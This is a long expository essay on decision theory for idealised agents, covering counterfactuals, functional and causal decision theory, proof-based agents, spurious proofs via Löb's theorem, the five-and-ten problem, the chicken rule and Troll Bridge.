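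The prize went to the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, who argues in *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (2022) that people make up counterfactuals but that causality is real. The laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so one might wonder whether the universe really develops from earlier states to later ones. But the universe started in a highly ordered state, and almost no final state, run backwards, would lead to such a beginning. The best explanation, tailcalled thinks, is that the universe began in that ordered state and developed forwards.

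If this is right, the causal theorist's arrows correspond to something in the world. This doesn't help the functional theorist, who needs arrows from a mathematical fact to physical events.

tailcalled also explains why people reason with counterfactuals. Evolution tried out many slightly different organisms in a causal world, and those that reproduced became common. This history consists of actual events, so one can state it without saying what any organism would have done. tailcalled adds that it is more enlightening to explain the organisms' success by their causal reasoning, and concedes that Leong's circle may return at this point. In any case, evolution can at most explain why people reason as they do. Our ancestors presumably never met exact copies of themselves, so their success is poor evidence about how to treat one.

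The post also sketches a proof in favour of causal decision theory. A designer chooses between two programs that differ only in that the second follows causal decision theory in some decisions where the first does not. The second then has the higher expected utility, given three assumptions:

- The program affects the world only through its outputs.
- Computation is unlimited.
- The designer cares only about the consequences of running the program.

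tailcalled admits that none of these is realistic. Martín Soto objects in a comment that comparing two decision theories by their results already requires a decision theory. This is a fair criticism of the proof, in which the designer judges each program by what running it would cause.

### Accepting the circle

Leong thinks some circularity is tolerable. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022), he discusses an argument by Stephen Casper, who imagines an agent outside the universe choosing the source code for an agent inside it. Casper argues that the outside agent, which follows causal decision theory, should give the inside agent functional decision theory. This looks self-defeating, because anyone who concludes that causal decision theory is mistaken seems to lose their reason to trust its recommendation. Leong replies that everyone has to reason from somewhere. He sees the change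 of theory as a step towards *reflective equilibrium*, a state people reach by adjusting their principles and judgements until they fit together.

Casper and tailcalled both start with a designer who reasons causally, but they recommend different theories because tailcalled assumes that a program affects the world only through its outputs. That assumption is false if, for example, the code is public, because others can read it and predict what the program will do. In such cases, tailcalled accepts that causal decision theory fails. So a designer who expects a predictor to read A's code should make A take one box, but she should make A defect against an independently built twin, which A's code cannot affect. Casper's starting point therefore leads to a theory that agrees with functional decision theory about predictors who read the code, but not about every twin.

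A causal decision theorist may not need to revise her view. She usually distinguishes choosing a theory from choosing an act, so she can accept Casper's advice to the designer and still take both boxes herself. She may therefore already be in reflective equilibrium. If we accept the circle as benign, each side can keep its theory, but we still don't know which theory is right about the copy.

### Forgetting instead of supposing

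In the earlier post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Leong tries to construct counterfactuals without supposing anything impossible. He objects that causal decision theorists imagine an inconsistent history, in which someone is a defector right up to the decision and then magically cooperates. Functional decision theorists avoid some of the inconsistency by changing the prediction as well, but they still suppose that a function has an output it doesn't have.

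Leong suggests that the agent should instead forget some of what she knows until more than one consistent world remains, then compare those worlds. His main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect. An agent who sees the million can be sure that she will take one box, so she has nothing to decide. If she forgets that the box is full, two kinds of agent remain possible: one who sees a full box and takes only that box, and one who sees an empty box and takes both. The first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets $1,000, so one-boxing is better.

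Every world in the comparison is consistent, which is a real improvement. But the result depends on what the agent forgets. Suppose A knows that it will cooperate, that its twin will cooperate, and that both run the same code on the same input. There are two ways to make room for a choice:

- A forgets both moves but remembers that the code and input are the same. Either both cooperate or both defect, so A does better by cooperating, with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.
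- A forgets its own move and that the code is the same, but remembers that the twin cooperates. A can now cooperate for $1,000,000 or defect for $1,001,000, so it does better by defecting.

Both ways leave two consistent worlds, so we can't choose between them by checking for consistency. Leong himself describes a similar case, in which a predictor knows that each of two people will choose option A if told either that the other will choose A or that the other will make the same choice. A person told the first fact will treat the other's choice as fixed, while a person told the second will treat it as linked to her own. Leong accepts that each may be right relative to what she knows.

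He says that a theory of these counterfactuals has to specify which information to erase, and he leaves a general method for future work. When he restates the proposal in terms of functions, he replaces the agent's function with a similar one that gives the other output, and makes the same replacement in every process subjunctively linked to it. We need a list of the linked processes before we can do this.

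A natural rule would be to remember every procedure and input but forget every output. A would then remember that its twin runs the same code but forget what the twin does, which gives the functional theorist's answer. But the procedures and inputs determine the outputs, so only one world is logically consistent with what A remembers. Other worlds seem possible only because A has not yet computed the outputs. The rule therefore needs an account of uncertainty about mathematical facts.

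### Writing the dependence into a program

Functional decision theory can also do without counterfactuals by treating a decision as a search over programs. We describe the environment as a program, Env, whose input is the agent's *policy*, a complete plan for how to act on each possible observation. The agent runs Env with each available policy p and adopts the one with the highest utility, Env(p). Each run is an ordinary computation, so the agent never has to suppose that a function has an output it lacks. For the twin dilemma, Env might be:

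agent's move = policy()

twin's move = policy()

utility = the agent's payoff from these two moves

Env returns 1,000,000 with a policy that always cooperates and 1,000 with one that always defects. The agent should therefore cooperate, which seems to follow from simple arithmetic.

But the program calls policy() twice, and the second call means that the twin's move will change with whatever policy we try. Suppose another programmer writes the second line differently, using the code of the existing agent A, which in fact cooperates:

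agent's move = policy()

twin's move = A()

utility = the agent's payoff from these two moves

Env now returns 1,000,000 for cooperating and 1,001,000 for defecting, so the agent should defect. If we give either program A's own policy, both moves are "cooperate" and the result is 1,000,000, so the two programs describe what actually happens equally well. They differ only on policies that A does not have, so we can't tell which program to use by observing what A and its twin do.

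To turn Nesov's world program into Env, the programmer has to decide which of the two occurrences of A() to replace with policy(). Replacing both gives the functional theorist's answer, and replacing only the first gives the causal theorist's. The programmer has therefore already decided what the agent's choice controls when making the replacements.

We can also represent causal decision theory by keeping both calls to policy() and adding a line that overwrites the agent's move after the program has computed the twin's, much as a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the agent's hardware after a predictor has finished her work. If agents really could override their programs undetected, they would do better to take both boxes. The extra line represents how causal theorists evaluate an act, just as replacing both calls represents how functional theorists evaluate a policy. Causal theorists don't claim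 that agents can override their programs, though a functional theorist may read the line that way and conclude that causal decision theory misdescribes the environment.

With this notation, two people who disagree can find the line of the program on which they differ, although the program doesn't establish who is right. With 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, a functional theorist writes the reversed copy as 3 − policy() and the calculator as 6288 + 1048, which doesn't call policy(). A predictor who proves theorems about A's code is harder to write down, because the programmer has to decide whether to give her A's code or the code of the policy under consideration. The forecaster's records may be fixed numbers, or some may be calls to policy().

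Nesov wanted the agent to work out the dependence itself. The agent could attempt this with material implication, since it can try to prove "if A() = 2, the payoff is $1,000" without anyone first marking which calls may vary.

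## Can material implication take the place of counterfactuals?

A material conditional, "if P then Q", means "not P, or Q", so we can evaluate it without closest worlds or a graph of what depends on what. If an agent could choose well using only material conditionals, it would not need a theory of counterpossibles.

### Why true conditionals are not enough

Suppose A outputs 1. Then "if A() = 2, the copy outputs 1", "if A() = 2, the copy outputs 2" and "if A() = 2, 6288 + 1048 = 7337" are all true as material implications, because A() = 2 is false. If a choice controlled a computation whenever two true conditionals about the choice gave that computation different outputs, A would control every computation, including the calculator's as well as its copy's.

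An agent that relies on true conditionals can also choose badly. A commenter on Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) imagines an agent, A, in a world that pays 1,000 if A outputs 1 and 5 if it outputs 2. A consults a module that assigns 99% probability to "if A() = 1, the payoff is 1" and 99% to "if A() = 2, the payoff is 5". A therefore outputs 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are true, but the first is true only because A didn't output 1. The commenter had once hoped to test such modules by how much probability they gave to false statements, but this module would pass.

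### Searching for proofs

Slepnev's solution is to count only the implications that the agent can prove before it chooses. His agent is deterministic and has the source code of both itself and the world program. It works as follows:

1. Search for proofs, up to a fixed maximum length, of statements of the form "if A() = a, the payoff is u".
2. When the search ends, find the proved statement with the highest u.
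3. Output the a in that statement.

In the earlier world program for Newcomb's problem, the first line sets the contents of box B from A's output, and the second line adds $1,000 for taking both boxes. The agent assumes that A() = 1. The first line then puts $1,000,000 in box B and the second line adds nothing, so the agent has proved "if A() = 1, the payoff is $1,000,000". Next, it assumes that A() = 2. Box B is empty and the second line adds $1,000, so it has proved "if A() = 2, the payoff is $1,000". Neither proof uses the details of A's code. The agent compares the two payoffs and outputs 1. This makes the "if" clause of the first implication true, so the actual payoff is $1,000,000.

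The agent relied on an implication about A() = 2 whose "if" clause is false. Even so, if its axioms are consistent and its proof search is long enough, it finds only one payoff for each act. Suppose it could prove both "if A() = 2, the payoff is $1,000" and "if A() = 2, the payoff is $2,000". Then A() = 2 would imply a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including a payoff of a billion dollars. A long enough search would reach that proof, and the agent would output 2. Its axioms would then imply several different payoffs at once, so they would be inconsistent.

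The agent can't use this argument to predict its own choice, because the argument assumes that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent can't rule out finding a proof that two-boxing pays a billion dollars. If it could prove what it was going to do, it could also prove that every other act would end badly, and such *spurious proofs* can lead it to a bad choice.

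Slepnev's argument guarantees the payoff only for the act the agent actually takes. The commenter who described the misleading module also points out that the argument does not show, in any similar sense, that the agent would have received $1,000 by taking both boxes. The claim that it would have has no clear meaning here beyond the fact that the agent found the proof.

The limit on proof length ensures that the search ends. An agent that simulated the world program instead would reach a call to A, which would start another simulation, and so on forever. Slepnev admits that the method is completely impractical. He wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still consider actions it will not take.

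Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that starts with the best outcome and works down. In the twin dilemma, it first looks for a proof that cooperating or defecting brings $1,001,000. It finds no proof for either move, because the twins' moves always match. It then tries $1,000,000, finds a proof for cooperating, and cooperates.

### Finding the dependence

For the world program above, the agent could compare its actions without proofs by replacing every A() with 1, running the program, doing the same with 2, and comparing the results. This method fails when the prediction comes from Nesov's A2(), which has the same output as A but different code. Replacing A() leaves the call to A2() unchanged, so box B has the same contents in both runs, and taking both boxes looks better by $1,000.

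In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov gives a version that makes this mistake even more tempting. The world program has a parameter called "action" for the agent's act, while the prediction still comes from A2(). The parameter looks like the one thing that the agent controls. Nesov advises putting A() in its place, forgetting where the parameter was, and working out all the dependencies again from the definitions. If the agent can prove that A2() = A(), it can then prove:

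(if A() = 1, the payoff is $1,000,000) and (if A() = 2, the payoff is $1,000)

Nesov calls a statement like this a *moral argument*, because proving it justifies an act, in this case outputting 1. One of its two halves must be vacuously true, but the agent can't prove which. By making A() = 1 true or false, the agent therefore controls the output of a program that has no parameters.

Nesov calls this *ambient control* because the agent acts on the world from wherever something depends on its output, not only from where its body is. LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* describes the resulting theory as a variant of updateless decision theory. Nesov's theory uses first-order logic to reason about consequences, whereas Wei Dai had left that reasoning to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module".

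Nesov later extended the idea from programs to other mathematical structures. The agent starts with a theory such as Peano arithmetic or set theory and adds two symbols, one for its actual act and one for the actual outcome, and axioms that define them. The outcome can then be a real number, an infinite set or any other structure that axioms can describe. As before, the agent searches for proofs of the form "if the act is X, the outcome is Y". In principle, it can do this with any definition. Some definitions yield the same result for every act, and Nesov regards these as constant with respect to that agent.

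The agent has to work from the definitions, not the values they define. If it already knew that the outcome was 1,000 and could prove that some act led to 500, it could derive a contradiction by assuming that it takes that act, and then prove that the act led to any outcome at all.

### Which of the five computations count

On this criterion, A controls a computation if it can prove different outputs for different acts:

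| Computation | Proved output if A() = 1 | Proved output if A() = 2 | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Reversed copy | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Predictor, if A can prove her accurate | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Forecaster with fixed records | 1 | 1 | No |
| Calculator | 7336 | 7336 | No |

The calculator was a problem for the counterfactual criterion, whose defenders left out the arrow from A to the sum without explaining why. Under the material-implication criterion, the arrow is left out because A can prove the sum is 7336 without assuming anything about its own output. This criterion also distinguishes the calculator from the adding machine with A() in its formula. The two compute the same function, but A reasons from their definitions and can prove a different sum for each of its two acts only in the case of the adding machine. Nobody has to decide beforehand which calls to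 A may vary.

The predictor is harder because, if she works by proving theorems about A, A has to prove that her search will succeed and that her conclusion will be true. Soares and Fallenstein warn that arithmetic may be too weak to supply the proofs an agent needs when others are searching for proofs about that agent. Without a proof that the predictor is accurate, A can't work out the payoff of either act, even if the predictor is never wrong. An agent that compared guaranteed minimum payoffs would do even worse. It could prove that two-boxing pays at least $1,000 but only that one-boxing pays at least $0, so it would take both boxes and find box B empty.

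So whether A controls the prediction can depend on how long A can search for proofs. This seems wrong, because we usually distinguish what people control from what they know they control. But the criterion works only because A's ability to find proofs is limited. Suppose we instead counted everything provable from the axioms, however long the proof. A is a program that halts, so if it returns 1, "A() = 1" has a proof, perhaps a very long one, and assuming "A() = 2" would then imply every statement.

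It also matters which premises A may use. In the version of the smoking lesion where everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does, an agent that took this regularity as an axiom could prove "if I smoke, I have the lesion" and "if I refrain, I don't", so it would count the lesion as controlled and give up smoking. Similarly, an agent with the axiom that the forecaster is always right would count his forecast as controlled. Slepnev's agent avoids these mistakes because its premises about the world come only from source code. But an agent in the real world doesn't have the world's source code, so some of its premises would have to be generalizations from experience.

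The forecaster is actually right only 99% of the time, and no definite forecast follows from that statistic. The same limitation excludes some computations that functional decision theorists want to count as controlled by the agent's decision. For example, A can't prove what an opponent will do if he copies A's move 80% of the time. If a random device is the only source of error, a programmer can include the device in the world program and have the program return the average payoff. A can then prove that cooperating has the higher average. But this doesn't help if A is unsure whether some other procedure agrees with its own on this particular problem.

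### When the choice is over

One could use proved implications as a convenient method and still believe that there are facts about what would have happened. Jessica Taylor has set out a more radical view, *counterfactual nonrealism*, on which there are no such facts, only the acts an agent takes and the observations it gets. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so several acts are possible as far as it knows, and it can ask what each implies. Once it knows which act it took, there is no further question about what the others would have led to.

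Replacing counterfactuals with material implications avoids impossible worlds. Its main drawback is that the implications are informative only to someone who doesn't yet know what the agent does. Suppose an engineer has run A and seen it output 1. She can now prove "if A() = 2, the payoff is $1,000", but also "if A() = 2, the payoff is $5,000,000", so she can't use these implications to judge whether A chose well. Taylor recognizes this problem and now prefers a view on which an agent that chose differently would have had different source code.

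Slepnev likewise says that his method explains only an agent's counterfactuals about itself and would "fail miserably" if one agent used it to reason about another. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which an agent's entire code is "output Low", and the outputs High, Medium and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Suppose we use the procedure that starts with the best outcome to find the best output for this agent, and it checks Medium before High. There is a short proof that the agent does not output Medium, so "if it outputs Medium, the payoff is 3" is also provable. The procedure therefore recommends Medium, although High pays more.

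The engineer could use only the implications that A could prove before it chose. She could then check whether A chose well given what it could prove, but not whether it missed a better option whose payoff it could not prove. She could also put other agents into the world program and compare their payoffs, as Slepnev suggests. This is easy when the program refers to the agent only by visible calls. With A2(), she first has to decide whether to change the prediction along with the act, which is the question the criterion was supposed to settle.

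Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* defends counterfactuals that would still be informative after the choice. He argues that most people don't need counterpossibles to follow functional decision theory, because they are not certain which function they compute. They can suppose that their decision function, whichever it is, has a certain output. An agent that knows its own source code, as Slepnev's does, may not be able to avoid counterpossibles this way. For such agents, Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. To evaluate "if F were 2, box B would be empty", one considers other interpretations of the terms that make "F is 2" true, and checks whether "box B is empty" is also true on them. The engineer can do this whether or not she knows what A did. But the number of possible interpretations is vast,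 and Kocurek acknowledges that he lacks a complete theory.

### The happy dance

Abram Demski objects that a nonrealist should use conditional beliefs instead of material conditionals, because conditional beliefs fit the view better. If an agent is certain that it won't do an act, every material conditional with that act as its antecedent is trivially true, but probabilities conditional on the act are undefined, as one might expect if there is no fact to report.

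His main example comes from *The Happy Dance Problem*. An agent may receive a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. It starts with these utilities and probabilities:

| | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No money | $0 | 0.5 |
| Money, no dance | $1,000 | 0.1 |
| Money, dance | $900 | 0.4 |

The agent has to choose a policy before it learns whether it will get the money. Suppose it represents the policy of dancing by the material conditional "if I get the money, I dance". Conditioning on this only rules out the case in which it gets the money and doesn't dance. The policy of not dancing rules out the case in which it gets the money and dances. The expected utilities are:

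EU(dance) = 0.4 / 0.9 × $900 = $400

EU(don't dance) = 0.1 / 0.6 × $1,000 ≈ $167

The agent therefore decides to dance, because the probability that the money arrives is 0.44 given the conditional for dancing but only 0.17 given the other conditional. It treats its policy as controlling whether the money arrives, even though nobody is predicting the agent or rewarding it for dancing.

One commenter objects that an agent that chooses well would never dance, so it shouldn't think it probably will. Demski replies that accurate self-knowledge doesn't remove the problem. If the agent is almost certain that it would dance, it values dancing at about $450 and not dancing at almost nothing, because the conditional for not dancing rules out nearly every case in which it gets the money. If it is almost certain that it wouldn't dance, it values not dancing at about $500 and dancing at almost nothing.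 In both cases the agent does what it expects to do, so an agent that expects to dance keeps dancing.

Taylor replies that the agent should take the money into account before deciding whether to dance. The agent then compares $900 with $1,000 and doesn't dance. Demski accepts that material conditionals and conditional beliefs agree in this case. His example is therefore a problem only for an agent that evaluates whole policies before it makes any observations, as updateless decision theory requires. The example also doesn't directly affect Slepnev's proofs, because nothing in it lets the agent prove that it will get the money if it adopts the policy of dancing.

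For agents that choose policies, Demski proposes a different kind of conditional, about what the agent's code does when its input is "money". Such a conditional can be true or false even if the money never arrives. If its truth is independent of whether the money arrives, dancing is worth 0.5 × $900 = $450 and not dancing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, so the agent doesn't dance. If a predictor reads the code and gives money only to agents that would dance, the policy and the money are correlated, and the agent should dance.

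Demski thinks that anyone who accepts these conditionals has given up nonrealism, because they state facts about situations that may never occur. Taylor answers that they are ordinary mathematical facts about a program, which is plausible because anyone can run the program on that input. But the agent also needs beliefs about how probable the money is given each policy, and Demski concedes that the source of those beliefs is still unclear.

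## What goes wrong when an agent can prove facts about its own choice?

Slepnev's agent avoids spurious proofs because it examines every proof up to a high limit before choosing. A less careful search can mislead an agent even in an easy problem.

### Five dollars or ten

Suppose that A can take either $5 or $10 and keeps whatever it takes. The world program is:

U() = 5 if A() = 5, and 10 if A() = 10

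In the *five-and-ten problem*, A takes the $5 because it has found a valid proof of this statement:

F: if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0.

F is a material implication, so it is true if A takes the $5, even though it looks false. The puzzle is how A could prove F before choosing.

The answer depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal theories such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write □P for "PA proves P". One might expect PA to prove □P → P for every statement P, since this says only that if PA proves P, then P is true. Löb showed that PA can prove this only for statements that it also proves outright:

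If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction.

Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs are a problem for agents of this kind. Slepnev then constructed an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), where "UDT" stands for updateless decision theory. His agent gets its proofs from a malicious search program. In the five-and-ten problem, this program would go through all possible proofs until it found one of F, and pass that proof to A. A would check the proof and, if it was valid, take the act with the higher payoff according to F. Without a valid proof, A would decide in some other way. We can now reason as follows:

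1. Suppose that PA proves F.
2. The search program will find a proof, and A will check it. According to F, taking $5 pays 5 and taking $10 pays 0, so A takes the $5.
3. Then U() = 5, so the first half of F is true. A() = 10 is false, so the second half is true too.
4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the code of A, the search program and U, so PA can reproduce them. It therefore proves □F → F.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F.

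So there is a proof of F, the search program finds it, and A takes the $5 without making a logical mistake. Slepnev concludes that an agent can't rely on just any source of valid proofs, because valid proofs can make it choose arbitrary acts. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a similar program could look for a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. A would then take both boxes and find box B empty.

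### What the argument needs from the search

Step 2 assumes that a proof of F would make A take the $5. This has to be something PA can prove about the search, and it depends on three features:

- **Order.** The search must reach a proof of F before it reaches a proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", which follows directly from the world program. The malicious program ensures this by looking for nothing else.
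- **Stopping rule.** A must act on F as soon as it has the proof. If it kept searching and then chose the act with the highest proved payoff, it would also find that taking $10 pays 10, and would take the $10.
- **Length limit.** The search must have no limit, or one that leaves room for the proof of F. Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, so a limited search needs a bounded version of the theorem, which requires further assumptions.

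Slepnev's earlier agent doesn't have the stopping rule that the argument needs. But its limit on proof length has to be high enough to include the genuine proofs, and Slepnev later called this limit a "magic constant" that can't be derived from the world program alone.

A badly behaved search can also arise by accident. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The genuine proof that $10 is better has to include the steps of this calculation, but the spurious proof doesn't need them and can be short. A programmer who sensibly tells the agent to start with acts that are likely to have short proofs may therefore make it find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof might lead the agent to the right act.

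### Playing chicken

One repair is to give the agent a rule that it applies before anything else: if it proves that it will not take action a, it takes a. This is the *chicken rule*, also called playing chicken with the universe or the diagonal method. In Nesov's first version, the agent immediately performs any action that implies absurdity.

Suppose that PA proved both "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 10". Since U() can't have two values, PA would also prove that A() is not 10. The rule would then make A take the $10, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, this can't happen, so there is no spurious proof about the $10.

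A real agent can apply the rule only to proofs up to some length. Suppose the genuine implications both have proofs of at most L steps. If a spurious implication about the $10 also had a proof of at most L steps, combining it with the genuine one would prove in slightly more than 2L steps that A() is not 10. The agent is therefore safe if it checks all proofs up to that length for predictions of its own choice before acting on any implication, but its programmer has to know L.

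Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on an idea that he and Nesov developed, removes the limit. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that correctly says whether any given program will ever stop. The agent can use it to find out whether a statement has a proof of any length, by asking about a program that searches for one. It then proceeds in three steps:

1. If PA proves that A() is not a, for some act a, do a.
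2. Otherwise, for each act a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u".
3. Do the act with the highest payoff found.

In the five-and-ten problem, the genuine implications follow from the world program without reference to A's code, and the chicken rule excludes all others, so the agent takes the $10. The same reasoning makes it take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with an exact copy. In general, it does whatever act PA proves to be best, if there is one. PA can't prove that the agent has only genuine implications, since the argument for this assumes that PA is sound.

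Unlike Slepnev's earlier version, the oracle version gives a precise meaning to "the best act" in a deterministic world, but it requires a halting oracle, which no one can build. Its second step also gives the agent nothing useful to do when some act has no provable payoff. Slepnev reports that this often happens in games where the players are not in symmetrical positions.

### Could a different search do without the rule?

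Tsvi Benson-Tilsen examined this question in *UDT with known search order*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), he gives an algorithm that predicts what proof-based agents will do in a predictable universe if they search for proofs in a simple order and know this order. It follows that these agents can guarantee optimal behavior only by playing chicken against potential spurious proofs.

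Löb's theorem roughly explains why. Suppose an agent never does *a* after finding a proof that it won't. Then PA can prove from the agent's code that if PA proves the agent won't do *a*, the agent won't do *a*. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent won't do *a*. This argument doesn't depend on the payoff for *a*, so the agent will avoid *a* however large the payoff is. Changing the order in which such an agent searches for proofs can't help unless the new order amounts to playing chicken.

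The algorithm of Soares and Fallenstein, which starts with the best outcome and works down, does this without a separate rule. In the five-and-ten problem, it begins with $10 and soon finds a proof that taking the $10 pays 10. A proof of F wouldn't make it take the $5, so step 2 of the argument fails.

More generally, suppose PA proves the agent won't do a. Anything follows from a false supposition, so PA also proves that if the agent does a, it gets the best possible outcome. The agent will then do a, unless it first finds another act that PA proves leads to that outcome. Doing a would contradict the proof, so if PA is consistent, the agent must do the other act and get the best outcome. If PA has no such proof for any act, all the implications the agent finds are genuine. Either way, the agent gets the best outcome it can prove to be attainable.

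This guarantee covers only the agent's reasoning about itself, so the algorithm can still fail for other agents, such as the program that always outputs Low. The algorithm also needs a halting oracle.

### Troll Bridge

The repairs all assume that once the agent has no proof of what it won't do, the remaining implications are a good guide. Demski's *Troll Bridge* challenges this assumption. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and thinks the story may have come from Benson-Tilsen.

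A wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if A crosses "for a dumb reason". In the basic version, the troll does this if PA, the theory that A uses to reason, is inconsistent. A can also stay off the bridge and take a worse route through the stream. The payoffs are:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Stay off | 0 | 0 |

Since staying off certainly pays 0, we can give A a very simple code: cross if PA proves "if A crosses, U = 10", and otherwise stay off. Let T be the statement "if A crosses, U = −10". PA can now reason as follows:

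1. Suppose that PA proves T.
2. Suppose also that A crosses.
3. By A's code, PA must have proved "if A crosses, U = 10".
4. Together with T, this means that PA proves that A does not cross.
5. But PA can verify that the proof in step 3 exists, and it knows A's code, so it also proves that A crosses.
6. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
7. So if PA proves T, then T is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T.

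A therefore has a proof that crossing would be disastrous, and if PA is consistent, it stays off the bridge.

The order of the first two steps matters. Demski first supposes that A crosses, then that there is a proof, and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that A crosses. A commenter objects that this is not a valid use of the theorem in general. Starting with the proof, as above, avoids the problem.

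*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* presents a similar problem without the troll and with a shorter derivation. If A crosses, PA has proved that crossing pays 10, so PA can also prove that A crosses and gets 10. But A gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, is inconsistent. Scott Garrabrant proposed the conjecture in the title in an attempt to identify genuine counterfactuals by the lengths of proofs.

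### Why the chicken rule does not help

The chicken rule applies only if PA proves that A will stay off the bridge, and a consistent PA can't prove this. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including "if A crosses, U = 10", and A would cross. A proof that A stays off would therefore also prove that PA is consistent.

If we add the rule to A's code anyway, A also crosses if PA proves that it won't. PA could verify that proof too and infer from the rule that A does cross, so PA would again be inconsistent, and the derivation of T still works.

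Under the rule, PA can't disprove that A crosses, but only because PA can't prove its own consistency. When A supposes that it crosses, it is therefore supposing that its own logic is inconsistent. This did no harm in the five-and-ten problem, where taking $10 pays 10 whatever the agent's reason, but the troll makes the payoff depend on the reason.

Demski objects that A is certain crossing the bridge would lead to disaster, when it should be uncertain. A also reasons as if its choice controlled whether arithmetic is consistent. He doesn't object to A's staying off the bridge, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its logic is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

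He compares this to the smoking lesion. An inconsistency in A's logic would make both A cross and the troll blow up the bridge, just as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. A avoids crossing because it would be a sign of the inconsistency. In Troll Bridge, the source code is enough to produce this mistake. Slepnev's agents had seemed safe from it because they take their premises about the world only from source code.

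### A version with probabilities

An agent that can take calculated risks should do better. Demski considers one that is certain of whatever is provable and follows a probabilistic chicken rule, which means it takes any act to which it gives a probability of 0. Otherwise it chooses the act with the higher expected utility, and stays off the bridge if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of 0.

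If the agent thought there was a 1% chance that it would cross for this reason, one would expect it to value crossing at

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8.

But suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and that the agent crosses. It can't have crossed to maximize expected utility, because it would have valued crossing at −10 and staying off at 0. It must have followed the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. By Löb's theorem, crossing provably yields −10, so the agent stays off. It would do the same if the explosion lowered utility by only 0.000001, because it thinks the explosion is certain if it crosses.

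*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a simpler case with a similar mistake. An agent will almost certainly do a suboptimal act, and will do the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. When it supposes that it does the best act, it concludes that it is damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset. It may therefore prefer the worse act.

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to avoid this difficulty by studying agents that maximize expected utility. Troll Bridge suggests that replacing proofs with probabilities may not be enough. Experience may not help either. Demski describes a learning agent that crosses safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then finds the proof and stops crossing.

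### Which assumption to deny

Some commenters accept A's reasoning. They argue that if A crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so anyone who knew A's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. Another commenter agrees that an observer should expect an explosion, but thinks that A should consider only the effects of its act while it is deciding.

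Demski illustrates the difference with chess. A player can force checkmate by endangering her queen, but she decides against it because she reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. Demski grants that a move can be evidence of how well she will play later. He objects to circular cases, in which the move looks bad only because of the bad play it supposedly predicts. He is less sure that this criticism applies to the proof-based agent, which has an independent reason not to risk crossing, than to the probabilistic agent, which could accept the risk. This seems right, and it makes the probabilistic version the stronger objection.

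If A reasoned in a stronger theory with the consistency of PA as an axiom, it could prove this bridge safe and cross it. But a troll who checked the consistency of the stronger theory would recreate the problem. A could instead be coded to cross by default when it finds no proof either way, so that crossing would no longer show that PA had proved anything. Demski answers that the troll could blow up the bridge whenever A acts by default. He expects a similar derivation to work in that case, though he hasn't checked it in detail.

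A third option is to reject step 3, which infers from A's crossing that its search for a proof succeeded. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* identifies this as the step that reasons backwards from effect to cause. An intervention on the act would cut the link between the act and its cause, so nothing about the proof search would follow from A's crossing. But logical reasoning has no good equivalent of this cut.

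Demski would instead let the agent's expectations conflict with what it has proved. In his proposal, the agent learns its expectations from experience, and they have to be accurate for the acts it actually takes. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely can go on expecting 10, and if it crosses, that expectation is correct. But the agent must be willing to disregard a valid proof about what crossing implies, at least while it is choosing. Demski thinks any solution will need something similar, because an agent whose expectations always respect provable implications will have the same problem.

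### The search or the criterion?

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent goes wrong because of how it searches for proofs. The genuine implications are available, and an agent that plays chicken, explicitly or implicitly, will find them and no others. The material-implication criterion then correctly describes what the agent controls.

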